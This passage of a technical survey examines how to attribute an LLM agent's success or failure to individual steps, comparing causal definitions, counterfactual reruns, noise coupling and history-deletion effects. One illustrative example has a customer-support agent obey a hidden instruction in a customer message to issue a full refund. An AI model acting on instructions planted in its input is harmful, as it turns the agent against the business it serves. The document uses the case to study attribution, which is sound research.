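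Triantafyllou and colleagues object to this discount with a similar case. An assassin poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it at the next opportunity if it had still been clean. The usual count gives the assassin a responsibility of 1/2, but would give 1 without the second plan. An agent can therefore reduce its responsibility by being ready to do the same thing again. They propose not counting an agent's own actions in the contingency, which gives 1 in both cases. The same correction gives the agent in version B full responsibility, however good it is at recovering.

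### The same equations with a different verdict

Suppose an agent writes a correct patch (P = 1) and then runs the tests (T = 1), which would have caught any fault and led to a repair. The task succeeds if the patch was correct or the agent ran the tests:

Y = max(P, T)

This equation is the same as version A's, with different letters. Any definition that uses only the equations and the values must therefore treat the test run like one of the two lookups. Under the 2005 form and the NESS test, the test run is a cause of the success, and under the 2015 form it is part of a cause. But the test run found nothing and did not change what the agent did.

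Philosophers call this pattern bogus prevention. In the usual example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the antidote seems to play no part in the drinker's survival. Andreas and Günther point out that the equations for bogus prevention match those for overdetermination, and they admit that their own analysis has the same problem.

The best-known answer, proposed by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock among others, is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore any that are less normal than what actually happened. To show that the success depended on the test run, we have to consider a situation in which the patch was wrong and the agent ran no tests. If the agent's patches are usually correct, that situation is abnormal, so we ignore it and the test run no longer counts as a cause.

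This makes the result depend heavily on what counts as normal. If normal means what the agent usually does, the two lookups in version A would stop being causes along with the test run. The contingency there is that the agent looks nothing up and guesses, which is also abnormal for a competent agent. If doing nothing is the normal state, the lookups remain causes. Andreas and Günther report that Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that causation does not seem to depend on defaults in this way, and that the amended definitions still face counterexamples and invite new ones.

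Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a case that a normality ranking does not fix. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin sees which drink has the antidote and poisons the other, and the victim dies. Suppose the bodyguard chose the water. Under the 2015 form of the definition, that choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. If a normality ranking excludes the situation in which poison and antidote are in the same drink, the definition finds no cause, although the assassin's poisoning surely was one.

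Blanchard and Schaffer prefer to fix the model. For the test run, this means adding a variable for whether the agent made a repair:

Repair = T × (1 − P)

Y = max(P, Repair)

No repair took place, and with that fact held fixed, the success depends on the correct patch. The test run is then neither a cause nor part of one. This seems the better remedy for agents, because a log records whether the agent changed its patch after running the tests.

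### Switches

Contingencies create a problem of their own when an action only selects between two routes to the same result. Suppose a coordinating agent can send a task to either of two sub-agents, both of which would succeed. Let S = 1 if it chooses the first:

First sub-agent does the task = S

Second sub-agent does the task = 1 − S

Y = 1 if either does the task

The routing decision is a cause of the success under both Halpern-Pearl forms, even though Y is 1 whichever way the decision goes. If we set S to 0 and hold "Second sub-agent does the task" at its actual value of 0, nobody does the task and Y becomes 0. The decision is also a cause under the NESS test, because it belongs to a chain of sufficient sets that runs through the first sub-agent.

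In the philosopher Ned Hall's example, someone flips a railway switch and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. Andreas and Günther compare Lewis's 1973 account, Hitchcock's 2001 account and the 2005 and 2015 Halpern-Pearl definitions. Under all four, the switch is a cause of the arrival. They argue that accounts based on contingencies cannot easily avoid this result. Such accounts identify the real cause in preemption by holding a backup at its actual value, and the same method makes a switch count as a cause.

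A leave-one-out test handles the routing decision better. If the other sub-agent takes over, the task still succeeds, so the effect is zero. Crediting the decision for the success would train the coordinating agent to prefer one sub-agent for no reason.

The boulder that makes a hiker duck raises a similar problem. All four accounts count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival in the model Andreas and Günther use, where the ducking responds directly to the boulder coming loose. When a coding agent breaks a file and then repairs it, whether the break counts as a cause of success under the 2015 form depends on what prompts the repair. If the agent repairs the file because it remembers breaking it, we can remove the act of breaking but hold the file in its broken state. The agent then makes no repair and the task fails, so breaking the file is a cause of the success. If the agent repairs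 the file because a test fails, it still makes the repair under the same change, so breaking the file is not a cause.

Version B is close to a switch. In the runs where the agent would have queried the documentation, D = 1 − C, so Y = max(C, 1 − C), which is always 1. Lee and Bareinboim note that early preemption has the structure of a switch when the backup does not act because the main cause has. Andreas and Günther distinguish the two by whether the alternative would have helped to produce the outcome. Sending the task to the second sub-agent would have helped to complete it, whereas Suzy's not throwing a rock would not have helped to break the bottle. A failed lookup falls between these cases because it supplies no port number but prompts the agent to query the documentation.

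### Following what the agent actually used

Production accounts focus on the process that led to the outcome. An event counts as a cause if it brought the outcome about, even if the outcome would have occurred without it. In Andreas and Günther's version, one removes enough information about which events happened that the equations no longer determine whether the outcome occurred, then puts the event back. If the outcome follows, and still follows no matter which other actual events one also puts back, the event produced the outcome.

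In version A, if we forget both lookups and put back only the config read, the correct port number still follows. The config read is therefore a cause, and so is the documentation query. This procedure can't start for the routing decision, because the equations guarantee success even when we have forgotten everything. More realistic switches, where a sub-agent might be offline, for example, need an extra rule. Andreas and Günther's rule is that an event is not a cause if its absence would also have produced the outcome.

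Lee and Bareinboim combine production with dependence. Their definition has these requirements:

- The outcome depends on the event under some contingency, and the contingency uses only variables that the event does not affect.
- Some path leads from the event to the outcome, and each intermediate step on it is itself a cause of the outcome.
- The alternative to the event would not have met the same requirements of dependence and production.

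The restriction on contingencies rules out the routing decision as a cause, because both sub-agents' work depends on it and the tester may not hold either one's work fixed. It does not rule out the lookups in version A, where the documentation query would have happened anyway and the tester may set it to 0.

In version B, though, the documentation query depends on the config read, so it has to respond to changes in that read. The config read is therefore a cause only in the 10% of runs where the agent would not have recovered. Averaging over the random draws gives 0.1, the same as the leave-one-out effect.

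Adding one variable to the model reverses this. If the agent's readiness to query the documentation has its own variable, the config read does not affect that variable, and the tester may set it to 0. The config read is then a cause even when the agent would have recovered. Andreas and Günther's analysis depends on the model in the same way, because their diagram of early preemption has a separate neuron for the backup. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that telling preemption from switching depends on how one models the case, not on which definition one uses. In the two-assassins story, the backup is a second person, who obviously belongs in the model. It is less obvious whether an agent's readiness to try another source should be a variable.

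The verdicts so far are:

| Test | Each lookup in version A | Config read in version B | Routing to one of two capable sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | Part of a joint cause | Cause | Cause |
| NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Forgetting and putting back | Cause | Depends on the model | Not a cause |
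| Productive actual causation | Cause | Depends on the model | Not a cause |

A simpler way to follow production in an agent's run is to trace data flow, recording which earlier outputs each step reads. A step then looks irrelevant if no later step reads its output. He and colleagues argue that data flow is a poor guide to causal relevance, because a step can matter even if its output is never read, and can make no difference even if it is. They illustrate this with two examples but did not measure either.

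In one illustration, a coding agent searches a directory for some text and gets no matches. A data-flow analysis would classify the search as inert because it adds no content for later steps to use. But the agent may conclude from the empty result that the file it wants is elsewhere, and if that is wrong, the search decided the outcome. In the other, the agent reads a long file, which adds thousands of tokens to its history but changes none of its later actions. He and colleagues suggest confirming this by deleting the read and checking that the continuation stays the same.

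The empty search is a convincing counterexample to tracing copied content. The words "no matches" could count as data because the agent read them, but a language model can read its whole message history at every step. Nearly every step would then feed into every later one, and data flow would no longer distinguish between steps. The long file is a less convincing counterexample, because the proposed check can't tell an ignored file from a duplicate.

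### Definitions for sequences of decisions

Most of these definitions were developed from stories with two or three events. Triantafyllou and colleagues applied them to a standard mathematical model of several agents that act over many steps, each seeing only part of its surroundings. They wrote the model as structural equations with noise, using the Gumbel form for random choices. Each agent has an information state, which is everything its policy uses to choose an action. For a language-model agent, this would be the message history.

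They use the assassin with two opportunities to show what goes wrong without information states. Preventing the death requires changing both decisions, so the simple test, applied to sets of actions, identifies the cause of death as "poisoned the water at the first opportunity and did not poison it at the second". It is strange to blame the death partly on a decision not to poison, which the assassin made only because the water was already poisoned. If the water had been clean, the assassin would have faced different circumstances.

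Their own definition starts from a minimal set of changed actions that would have reversed the outcome, and divides them into a cause and a contingency. An action belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information when taking it, and to the contingency otherwise. The first poisoning is then the cause, and the decision at the second opportunity is part of the contingency. In Version B, reading the config is the cause by the same reasoning.

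The definition gives a stranger result for version A. Suppose the agent reads the config file and then queries the documentation. Without the config read, the message history at the time of the query would have been different, so the query goes into the contingency and only the config read is a cause. The lookups did the same work, but the earlier one gets all the credit because it came first. If the agent sends both lookups at once, they share an information state and both are part of the cause.

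When a single agent remembers everything and takes one action at a time, only the earliest changed action can be part of a cause, because every later action follows a changed history. The definition therefore suits agents with limited memory better than it suits language models.

The card-playing agents in the simulations had such a memory. Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards from their hands to win prize cards. Two agents following fixed rules played two opponents who chose their bids partly at random. Each agent's information state held only its remaining cards, the current prize and whether its team was ahead. For each of five deck sizes, the researchers took 50 games that the agents had failed to win and looked for the actions that caused the failure.

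They compared the simple test, the 2015 Halpern-Pearl form and their own definition. In more than half of the games where the two agents made 12 moves in total, the 2015 form put at least two moves in a cause that should have been in the contingency, and the simple test misplaced at least three. Most of the 12-move games had 13 or more causes under the 2015 form, and typically at least four of those were not minimal once the contingency counted toward their size.

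Correcting these verdicts changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of at most 50% to 112% in any one game, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. The new definition meets the standards for a correct verdict by design, so the simulations show how often the definitions disagree in ordinary play, but not which of them is right.

### The cost of searching for causes

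To find the causes, Triantafyllou and colleagues searched through all the alternative moves the agents could have made, changing at most four moves at a time. A game with 12 moves has 793 such sets of moves to change. A run of 64 steps has 679,120, not counting the choice of replacement for each step. In a card game, each alternative is one of a few cards and the simulation takes almost no compute, but a language-model agent could write almost anything at each step, and testing a change means rerunning the agent.

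Lee and Bareinboim found a faster algorithm for their own definition. On random models with 20 variables, each with at most three direct causes, it took a median of less than a second, while their implementations of older definitions exceeded a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables. The advantage shrinks as variables get more direct causes, and the algorithm is guaranteed to be fast only when both the number of direct causes and the length of the longest causal path stay fixed. An agent's run meets neither condition, because each action can depend on every earlier one and the longest path grows with the run.

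In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) estimate degrees of responsibility within a fixed computing budget instead of calculating them exactly. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of moves and focuses on the promising ones. Here the tree consists of possible changes to the agents' actions, and the search skips branches that can't affect the answer. For example, once a set of changes reverses the outcome, the search can skip any larger set that contains it, because the larger set can't be minimal. In three team-based card games, the method almost always came closer to the exact degrees than random search, brute-force search and simplified versions of itself.

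That comparison depends on knowing the random draws behind the original game. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic had to infer the draws, they sampled ones consistent with the players' moves, calculated responsibility for each sample and averaged the results. In some cases, the recorded moves contained too little information about the draws, and even unlimited computing time might not have brought the estimates close to the exact degrees of responsibility.

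## What should the later steps do after one is removed?

After removing a step, a tester still has to decide what happens to the steps that came after it. In version B of the port-number example, the agent read the config file and never queried the documentation, though it would have done so 90% of the time after a failed first step. The original run succeeded, so the effect of deleting the config read is 1 minus the success rate afterwards. That rate depends on how the tester treats the agent's later decisions:

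| Treatment of the later steps | Documentation query | Number written | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay every later action word for word | Never | Correct, copied from the original run | 1 | 0 |
| Let the agent re-decide everything | In 90% of reruns | Correct after a query, otherwise a wrong guess | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rule out the query, let the agent re-decide the number | Never | A wrong guess | 0 | 1 |

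All three effects are correct, but they measure different things. The 0 means the port number would still be right if the agent had written the same thing without reading the file. The 0.1 is how much this agent's success rate depends on the file. The 1 means the agent had no other source for the port in this run. To get the 1, the tester holds a contingency at its actual value, as in the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

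That approach requires the tester to know which later decision is the backup. Version B has only one backup, but an agent with command-line access might find a port number in a dozen ways, and the tester would have to rule out all of them.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

In a pinned continuation, the later steps repeat what they did in the original run. In a re-decided continuation, the agent chooses them again with new randomness. There is also a shared-noise continuation, in which the agent chooses again but with the random draws of the original run. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, defines an effect for each. Instead of deleting step k, Mahale draws its action again from the policy. With y as the original outcome, the definitions are:

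- Total effect, re-decided = E[Y with a new draw at step k and fresh noise afterwards] − y
- Total effect, shared noise = E[Y with a new draw at step k and the original noise afterwards] − y
- Direct effect = E[Y with a new draw at step k and the original actions afterwards] − y
- Mediated remainder = total effect with shared noise − direct effect

The signs are opposite to those of the leave-one-out effect, so a negative number means the outcome was better with the original action.

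A step's direct effect is what it did to the outcome without changing any later action. If an agent edits a file and the final tests read that file, the edit has a direct effect. The mediated remainder is what the step did by changing the agent's later choices. A lookup has no direct effect, because the information can reach the outcome only through the agent's later actions. For this reason, Wen and colleagues could not test information-gathering steps by replaying recorded actions.

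In version B, the shared-noise effect is 0 if the original value of U was below 0.9, and 1 otherwise. We can't tell from the log which case applies to a given run, because the agent never had to decide whether to query the documentation.

Splitting a step's total effect into a direct part and a part mediated by later steps can bring back the duplicate problem within a single step. Suppose a command downloads a settings file and also prints the port, which the agent then copies into a second file. The server starts if either file is correct. If we remove the download but hold the copying fixed, the server still starts, so the direct effect is zero. If we keep the download and remove only the copying, the server also starts. But if we remove the download and let the agent decide again, it has no port to copy and the server fails. Subtracting the direct effect from the total then assigns the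 whole effect to the mediated part, although the downloaded file was enough by itself.

The remainder is what the copying adds when the download is absent. Judea Pearl's 2001 formula makes the parts consistent with the total in the same way, by measuring one of them for the reverse change, from the new action back to the original. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends the formula to teams of agents, dividing a total effect between the agents' later actions and later changes in the state of their environment.

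### How an irrelevant step gets an effect

Letting the agent re-decide the later steps is the easiest option to run, but it can make an irrelevant step look important. In one of Shah's examples, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation.

Suppose the agent obeys such instructions half the time. If we redraw the order lookup and let the agent carry on, about half of the reruns end without a refund. The lookup seems to have changed the chance of a refund by 0.5, although it had no effect on the refund. The reruns differ from the original because the agent also decided again whether to give the refund, and sometimes it refused.

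Every step before the decision gets the same effect for the same reason, so the size of the effect can't show where the decision was. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing the decision to refund still prevents half of the refunds, while redrawing the steps after it prevents none, provided the agent always carries out its decision. In a synthetic three-step model where the middle step determined the outcome, the rule selected that step.

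Shah notes that isolating a step's direct effect would require using the same random numbers in both branches. He leaves this for later work because it is hard to do once the two message histories differ.

### A four-step chain

Mahale takes up that problem with an invented chain that is small enough to solve by hand:

a₀ = 0 or 1 with equal probability (an irrelevant step)

a₁ = 0 or 1 with equal probability (a retrieval)

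a₂ = 0 or 1 with equal probability (an irrelevant step)

a₃ = a₁ if u₃ < 0.9, otherwise 1 − a₁ (a tool call that usually follows the retrieval)

Y = 0.5 × a₁ + 0.5 × a₃

Half of the outcome comes directly from the retrieval and half from the tool call. In the run that Mahale analyzes, the four actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, and u₃ was 0.77, so Y was 1. The effects are:

| Step | Total effect, re-decided | Total effect, shared noise | Direct effect | Mediated remainder |
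|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2: irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh noise, step 0 looks exactly as important as the retrieval. If step 0 is redrawn, the agent also draws the retrieval again, so Y averages 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing only the retrieval gives the same average. Steps 2 and 3 also tie, because redrawing either one leaves the retrieval at 1 and has the agent draw the tool call again, so Y averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Mahale proves that both ties hold in every run of the chain, so more reruns would not break them.

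Shared noise does break them. After a change at step 0, the retrieval and the tool call keep their original draws and so their original values, and the effect is exactly 0. Redrawing the retrieval changes it to 0 half the time. Since u₃ is still 0.77, the tool call takes the same value as the retrieval, so Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the average effect is −0.50. If we pin the tool call at 1 instead, Y is 0.5 or 1, and the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 comes through the tool call.

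### When two paths cancel

With shared noise, an irrelevant step always scores exactly 0, but a relevant step can also score 0. If u₃ is 0.9 or more, the tool call is 0 when the retrieval is 1, and 1 when the retrieval is 0. Y is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval's total effect is exactly 0. The retrieval still has a direct effect of size 0.25, but an equal and opposite effect through the tool call cancels it. This happened in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs, close to the expected 10%. Fresh noise doesn't help, because the re-decided total effect is also 0 in these runs.

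Exact cancellation in this chain requires the two paths to have equal weight. When Mahale tried five other weights between 0.2 and 0.8, no exact zeros appeared.

With pass-or-fail scores, however, effects of exactly 0 should be common. Deleting the config read in version B removes one route to success but opens another, so its shared-noise effect is exactly 0 in nine runs out of ten.

Opposing paths also make it misleading to report the percentage of an effect that went through later steps. Mahale describes a retrieval that supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In a version of the chain with opposing paths, the retrieval's total effect is 0.30, combining a direct effect of −0.10 with a mediated remainder of 0.40, so the mediated share is 133%. Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1990s, but Mahale noticed it only after planning to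 rank steps by their mediated share.

### The tool call or the retrieval?

Mahale also applied Shah's point-of-commitment rule to 60 runs of the chain. The rule selected the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest shared-noise effect in 52 runs, so the two methods disagreed in those. In the other eight, the retrieval's effect had probably cancelled out.

Both answers can be right. The tool call was the last point where a different choice could have changed the outcome, but it carried out the choice made at the retrieval. Someone trying to stop a harmful action would put a check just before the tool call, while someone asking why the agent acted as it did would look at the retrieval.

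However, the rule's answer depends on slight randomness in the last step and on how many reruns the tester has the compute to do. If the tool call always followed the retrieval, redrawing it would change nothing, and the rule would select the retrieval. If the tool call departed from the retrieval 1% of the time, its effect would be 0.005 in size. The rule would then select the tool call if there were enough reruns to detect an effect that small, and the retrieval otherwise.

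All of these figures come from a synthetic chain. Mahale published a full plan for an experiment to test whether the logs of a live agent system show which steps affected its decisions, but had no suitable system to run it on.

### Rerunning both sides of the comparison

The total effects above compare an average over many reruns with a single original run, so chance variation averages out on only one side. Besides using shared noise, a tester can avoid giving credit to irrelevant steps by rerunning both sides.

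*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark in which a model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark restores the state before that step, inserts the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, called the placebo, and subtracts the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

In the run of Mahale's chain shown above, this comparison gives 0 for both irrelevant steps. Redrawing the retrieval gives an average Y of 0.5. Keeping it at 1 and redrawing only the tool call gives 0.95, so the retrieval's effect is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45. The tool call's effect is −0.05. The retrieval's effect is still 0.45 in size in the runs where its shared-noise effect cancels, because the comparison averages over how the tool call might have gone. For the same reason, it doesn't measure the role of luck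 in a particular run. This is the step effect that He and colleagues define, averaged over the possible replacements. It gives the config read in version B the same 0.1 as before.

Rerunning both sides takes more compute, and the comparison is noisy with only five reruns per side. If both sides succeed half the time, the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Canale and Soulis reduce this noise by keeping only failures that the agent rarely recovers from. In the 62 failures they kept, repeating the agent's own action led to success 3.5% of the time on average.

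Averaging over many original runs also removes the problem. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent with re-decided continuations. The method chooses up to four decisions in each run, restores the state before each one, makes the agent take a different action, and lets it finish once with fresh randomness. The credit for the original action is the original result minus the new one. In a single run, an irrelevant step gets a credit of 1 if the original happened to succeed and the rerun happened to fail, but it gets -1 if the reverse happens, so these errors tend to cancel over many runs.

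Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed step in an environment without randomness, the average credit equals the expected result after the original action minus the expected result after an alternative. For an irrelevant step, the two expected results are equal, so the average credit is zero. With the same training time on the same hardware, their agent solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 36.7% for an agent trained on final outcomes alone. This suggests that training can work despite the noise, though it doesn't show that the individual credits were accurate. Re-deciding the later steps is a bigger problem for someone who wants to explain one particular run.

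### The cost of pinning

Pinning the later steps can make the agent do something it would rarely do. When Mahale's redraw changes the retrieval from 1 to 0 and the tool call stays pinned at 1, the two contradict each other. The policy would do this about one time in ten, and the measured plausibility was 0.097. When the redraw left the retrieval at 1, plausibility was 0.899. Pooling the two cases gives about 0.5 no matter how reliable the tool call is, so Mahale reports them separately.

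Pinning becomes less plausible as the agent becomes more reliable. When the tool call follows the retrieval 99% of the time, plausibility falls to 0.010 in the runs where the retrieval changed. In version B, plausibility is zero because an agent that has read nothing never guesses the right port.

Testers can also pin the environment instead of the actions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes restoring the environment to its state at some point in the run, changing only the message history, and letting the agent continue. This measures the effect of what the agent read. For instance, if the agent deleted a file by mistake, the tester could remove the deletion from the history while the file stays missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this combination could not have arisen naturally. To measure the full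 effect of the mistake, the tester has to restart from before it happened or repair both the history and the file.

Replaying a run's exact code can give different results even when no step has been changed. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the declared settings, only 42 runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised that number to 68.

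Most of the mismatches were in the printed text, often in the expiry times of login tokens. If we count only the database changes and test results, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. So the different text hardly mattered for a pinned continuation, but an agent that re-decides would read it and might react to it.

### The cost of sharing noise

A tester must know what the noise in one run was to reuse it in another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They restored each state with the same random seed as the original run and followed a fixed policy, with no language model involved. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

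The saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Five restored copies of each state always matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Restoring the position removed every divergence. The policy retried failed tools, so the final scores never differed, and a tester who checked only outcomes would also have missed the problem.

Hosted language models add noise that testers may be unable to control. Mahale cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at a setting meant to remove randomness, produced 80 different completions.

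Even with the original random numbers, a changed history can change what they select. A common way to pick the next token is to draw a number u between 0 and 1. Each token corresponds to an interval as wide as its probability, and the program outputs the token whose interval contains u. After an ablation, the probabilities shift and the intervals move. Suppose the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

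| Token | Original interval | New interval | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.2 |

Reusing u, a method called quantile coupling, gives the same token 80% of the time. It sometimes replaces token B even though B's probability hasn't changed, because the change to A moved B's interval. Maximal coupling avoids this by keeping the original token unless its probability has fallen, and then switching only as often as necessary. Here it gives the same token 90% of the time, the most any method can achieve. In general, its agreement rate is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

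The difference between the methods can be much larger. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens and a distance of about 0.18, Mahale found that maximal coupling agreed 82% of the time and quantile coupling 41%. With 100,000 tokens, which is closer to a real vocabulary, agreement under quantile coupling fell as low as 0.4%, while maximal coupling stayed at 82%. Maximal coupling requires an extra run of the model at each step because it needs the probabilities under both histories. These results come from artificial probability distributions, and the quantile coupling figures vary a lot with how those distributions are constructed.

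Small disagreements also add up. If every token agreed 82% of the time, an action of 20 tokens would come out identical only about 2% of the time. This calculation is pessimistic, because a real model is nearly certain about many of its tokens and different wording can express the same action. But once one important token differs, the agent reads a different history, and the later probabilities can move further apart.

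A more basic difficulty is that different ways of writing the noise can produce identical logs but different effects. In Mahale's chain, the tool call matches the retrieval when u₃ is below 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. We could instead set the tool call to 1 whenever u₃ is below a threshold, which is 0.9 after a retrieval of 1 and 0.1 after a retrieval of 0. The tool call would match the retrieval as often as before.

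Suppose the retrieval was 1 and u₃ was 0.95, so the tool call was 0 and Y was 0.5. In Mahale's version, changing the retrieval to 0 flips the tool call to 1, and the effects cancel. In the alternative version, the tool call stays at 0 and Y falls to 0, so redrawing the retrieval has an effect of −0.25. The alternative is a maximal coupling, so the method Mahale recommends would remove the cancellation from this chain. Testers who report a shared-noise effect should therefore say which coupling they used.

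Shared noise can still work well when few decisions follow the change. In the preprint *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) had an agent built on the small model Llama 3 8B configure a simulated 5G base station. To estimate what would have happened if the user had made a different request, they reused the agent's recorded Gumbel noise and trained a neural network to infer the noise in the environment.

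Over 100 test cases, the method that reuses noise had an average error of 0.15 in its predicted data rates, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run with the new request. The correct answers came from rerunning the environment with its original random seed, so reusing noise should help. The agent also only had to choose a configuration and write a report, which left little room for its decisions to diverge.

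### How quickly runs diverge

On live websites, runs can diverge almost immediately. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was supposed to choose each action from a list of those available on the page. They removed the action it had chosen at the first step and let it decide again from there. It chose the same action as in the original run in only 28.1% of cases one step later, 22.2% two steps later and 27.3% three steps later. After one step, the pages the two runs had reached shared about half their words.

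Aghzal and colleagues don't report rerunning the agent with the full list as a baseline, so some of this divergence could come from random sampling and changes to the websites rather than from the removal. They also prevented the agent from repeating its first action, whereas a redraw from the policy would sometimes repeat it.

If other agents diverge this quickly, both pinning and sharing noise will be hard to apply to long runs. A pinned click may refer to a button that isn't on the new page, and reusing the original random numbers does little when the agent is choosing from a different list. The agent can still re-decide its later steps, but that doesn't isolate the effect of the removed step. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted a document and attribute every later change in their search agent's behavior to the deletion, but without a control run, some of those changes could be chance.

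## When does a deletion create a run the agent would never produce?

Letting an agent re-decide its later steps after a deletion avoids forcing implausible actions on it, but the agent still starts from the history the tester edited. That history may be one that the agent and its environment could never have produced together. The agent may then react to the gap as well as to the loss of the deleted content, and the measured effect combines the two. Mahale refuses to use removal for this reason.

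### What a deletion leaves behind

Suppose the agent in the port-number example opens the config file at turn 3, writes "the config file gives port 8443" at turn 4 and fills in the settings file at turn 5. Deleting all or part of turn 3 can do several kinds of damage:

- A result without its call: if the tester deletes only the request to open the file, the file's contents appear in the history although nobody asked for them. Some commercial interfaces reject such a history outright.
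- A reference to missing content: if turn 4 stays, the agent appears to have quoted a file it never opened.
- A mismatched environment: as in the earlier example of the deleted file, any change that turn 3 made on the computer stays in place.
- An empty message: in a team of agents, a deletion can leave a blank where the next agent's prompt normally contains a plan.

A tester can repair much of this by deleting the call and its result together, cutting the history off at that point so that nothing later refers to them, and restoring the environment. *Memory as Action* (2025), a paper on agents that prune their own histories, describes a less visible problem. A language model stores intermediate calculations for the text it has read, and the calculations for later passages reflect the earlier ones. If the tester hides a passage without redoing the calculations for the text after it, some of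 the hidden passage's influence remains.

How text is deleted may matter as well as how much. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted content from the histories of two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one condition, each tool output had a 50% chance of being replaced entirely by a short notice. In another, every output lost a random half of its tokens, and the agent saw the remaining fragments and a notice. Both conditions removed about half of the text before the agent could read it.

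Trae agent solved an average of 74.6 tasks with nothing deleted, 73 with whole outputs deleted, and only 29 when it saw fragments of outputs. It got stuck repeating one command in 8 runs with whole outputs deleted and in 67 with fragments. Based on the logs, Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have established, that the agent sometimes mistook the fragments for damage to the code and tried to repair it.

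Another possible explanation is that an agent that rereads a file has an even chance of seeing it whole in the first condition and no chance in the second. When the deletions came two turns later, so that the agent first saw every output intact, it solved 72 tasks in the first condition and 70 in the second. This result fits the rereading explanation somewhat better, because the fragments were still in the history but did little harm.

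### Unlikely histories and unlikely continuations

The probability of an edited run has two parts:

P(edited run) = P(edited history) × P(continuation | edited history)

Either part can be close to zero when the other is not. In version B, the agent starts with an uninformative step 20% of the time, so a history that begins with a folder listing is ordinary. But the agent never opens the config file and finds nothing, because the file always contains the port.

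| Edit to version B | Edited history | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Folder listing instead of the config read, agent re-decides | Likely | Likely |
| Folder listing instead of the config read, correct port pinned | Likely | Impossible |
| Config read returns a blank, agent re-decides | Impossible | Likely, given the blank |

Re-deciding therefore does nothing for the history, and Mahale's measure of pin plausibility covers only the continuation.

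An agent's likely continuation of an edited history can still be strange. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted all of Trae agent's reasoning, commands and tool outputs as soon as each turn ended, in every run the agent repeated one directory listing until it reached the 200-turn limit. The agent evidently behaves this way with such a history, but we can learn little from this about how much any one listing contributed to a normal run.

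### Measuring how unlikely a history is

The log-probability of a history is a sum over its actions and observations:

log P(history) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(oₜ | everything before it)

The first sum comes from the policy. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate it by feeding in the edited history and adding up the log-probabilities of the agent's own tokens. The second sum comes from the environment and is often unknown. The model's probability for a tool's output is a poor substitute, because a model may assign a high probability to "file not found" for a file that is always there.

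The total is hard to interpret by itself. An agent can word things in so many ways that any particular long history has a tiny probability. Deleting text also removes factors smaller than 1 from the product, so the edited history can be more probable than the original just because it is shorter. A fairer test is to sample new histories of similar length from the same agent and check whether the edited history's total is unusual among theirs.

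Averaging log-probability over tokens creates a different problem, because it can hide a passage that the deletion has made very unlikely. Suppose the agent would write "the config file gives port 8443" with probability 0.2 after reading the file, but with probability 0.0002 if the file is deleted from its history. The deletion makes the sentence 1,000 times less likely and lowers its log-probability by about 6.9. Averaged over a history of 5,000 tokens, the drop is only 0.0014 per token. Testers should therefore score each remaining passage separately, before and after the deletion.

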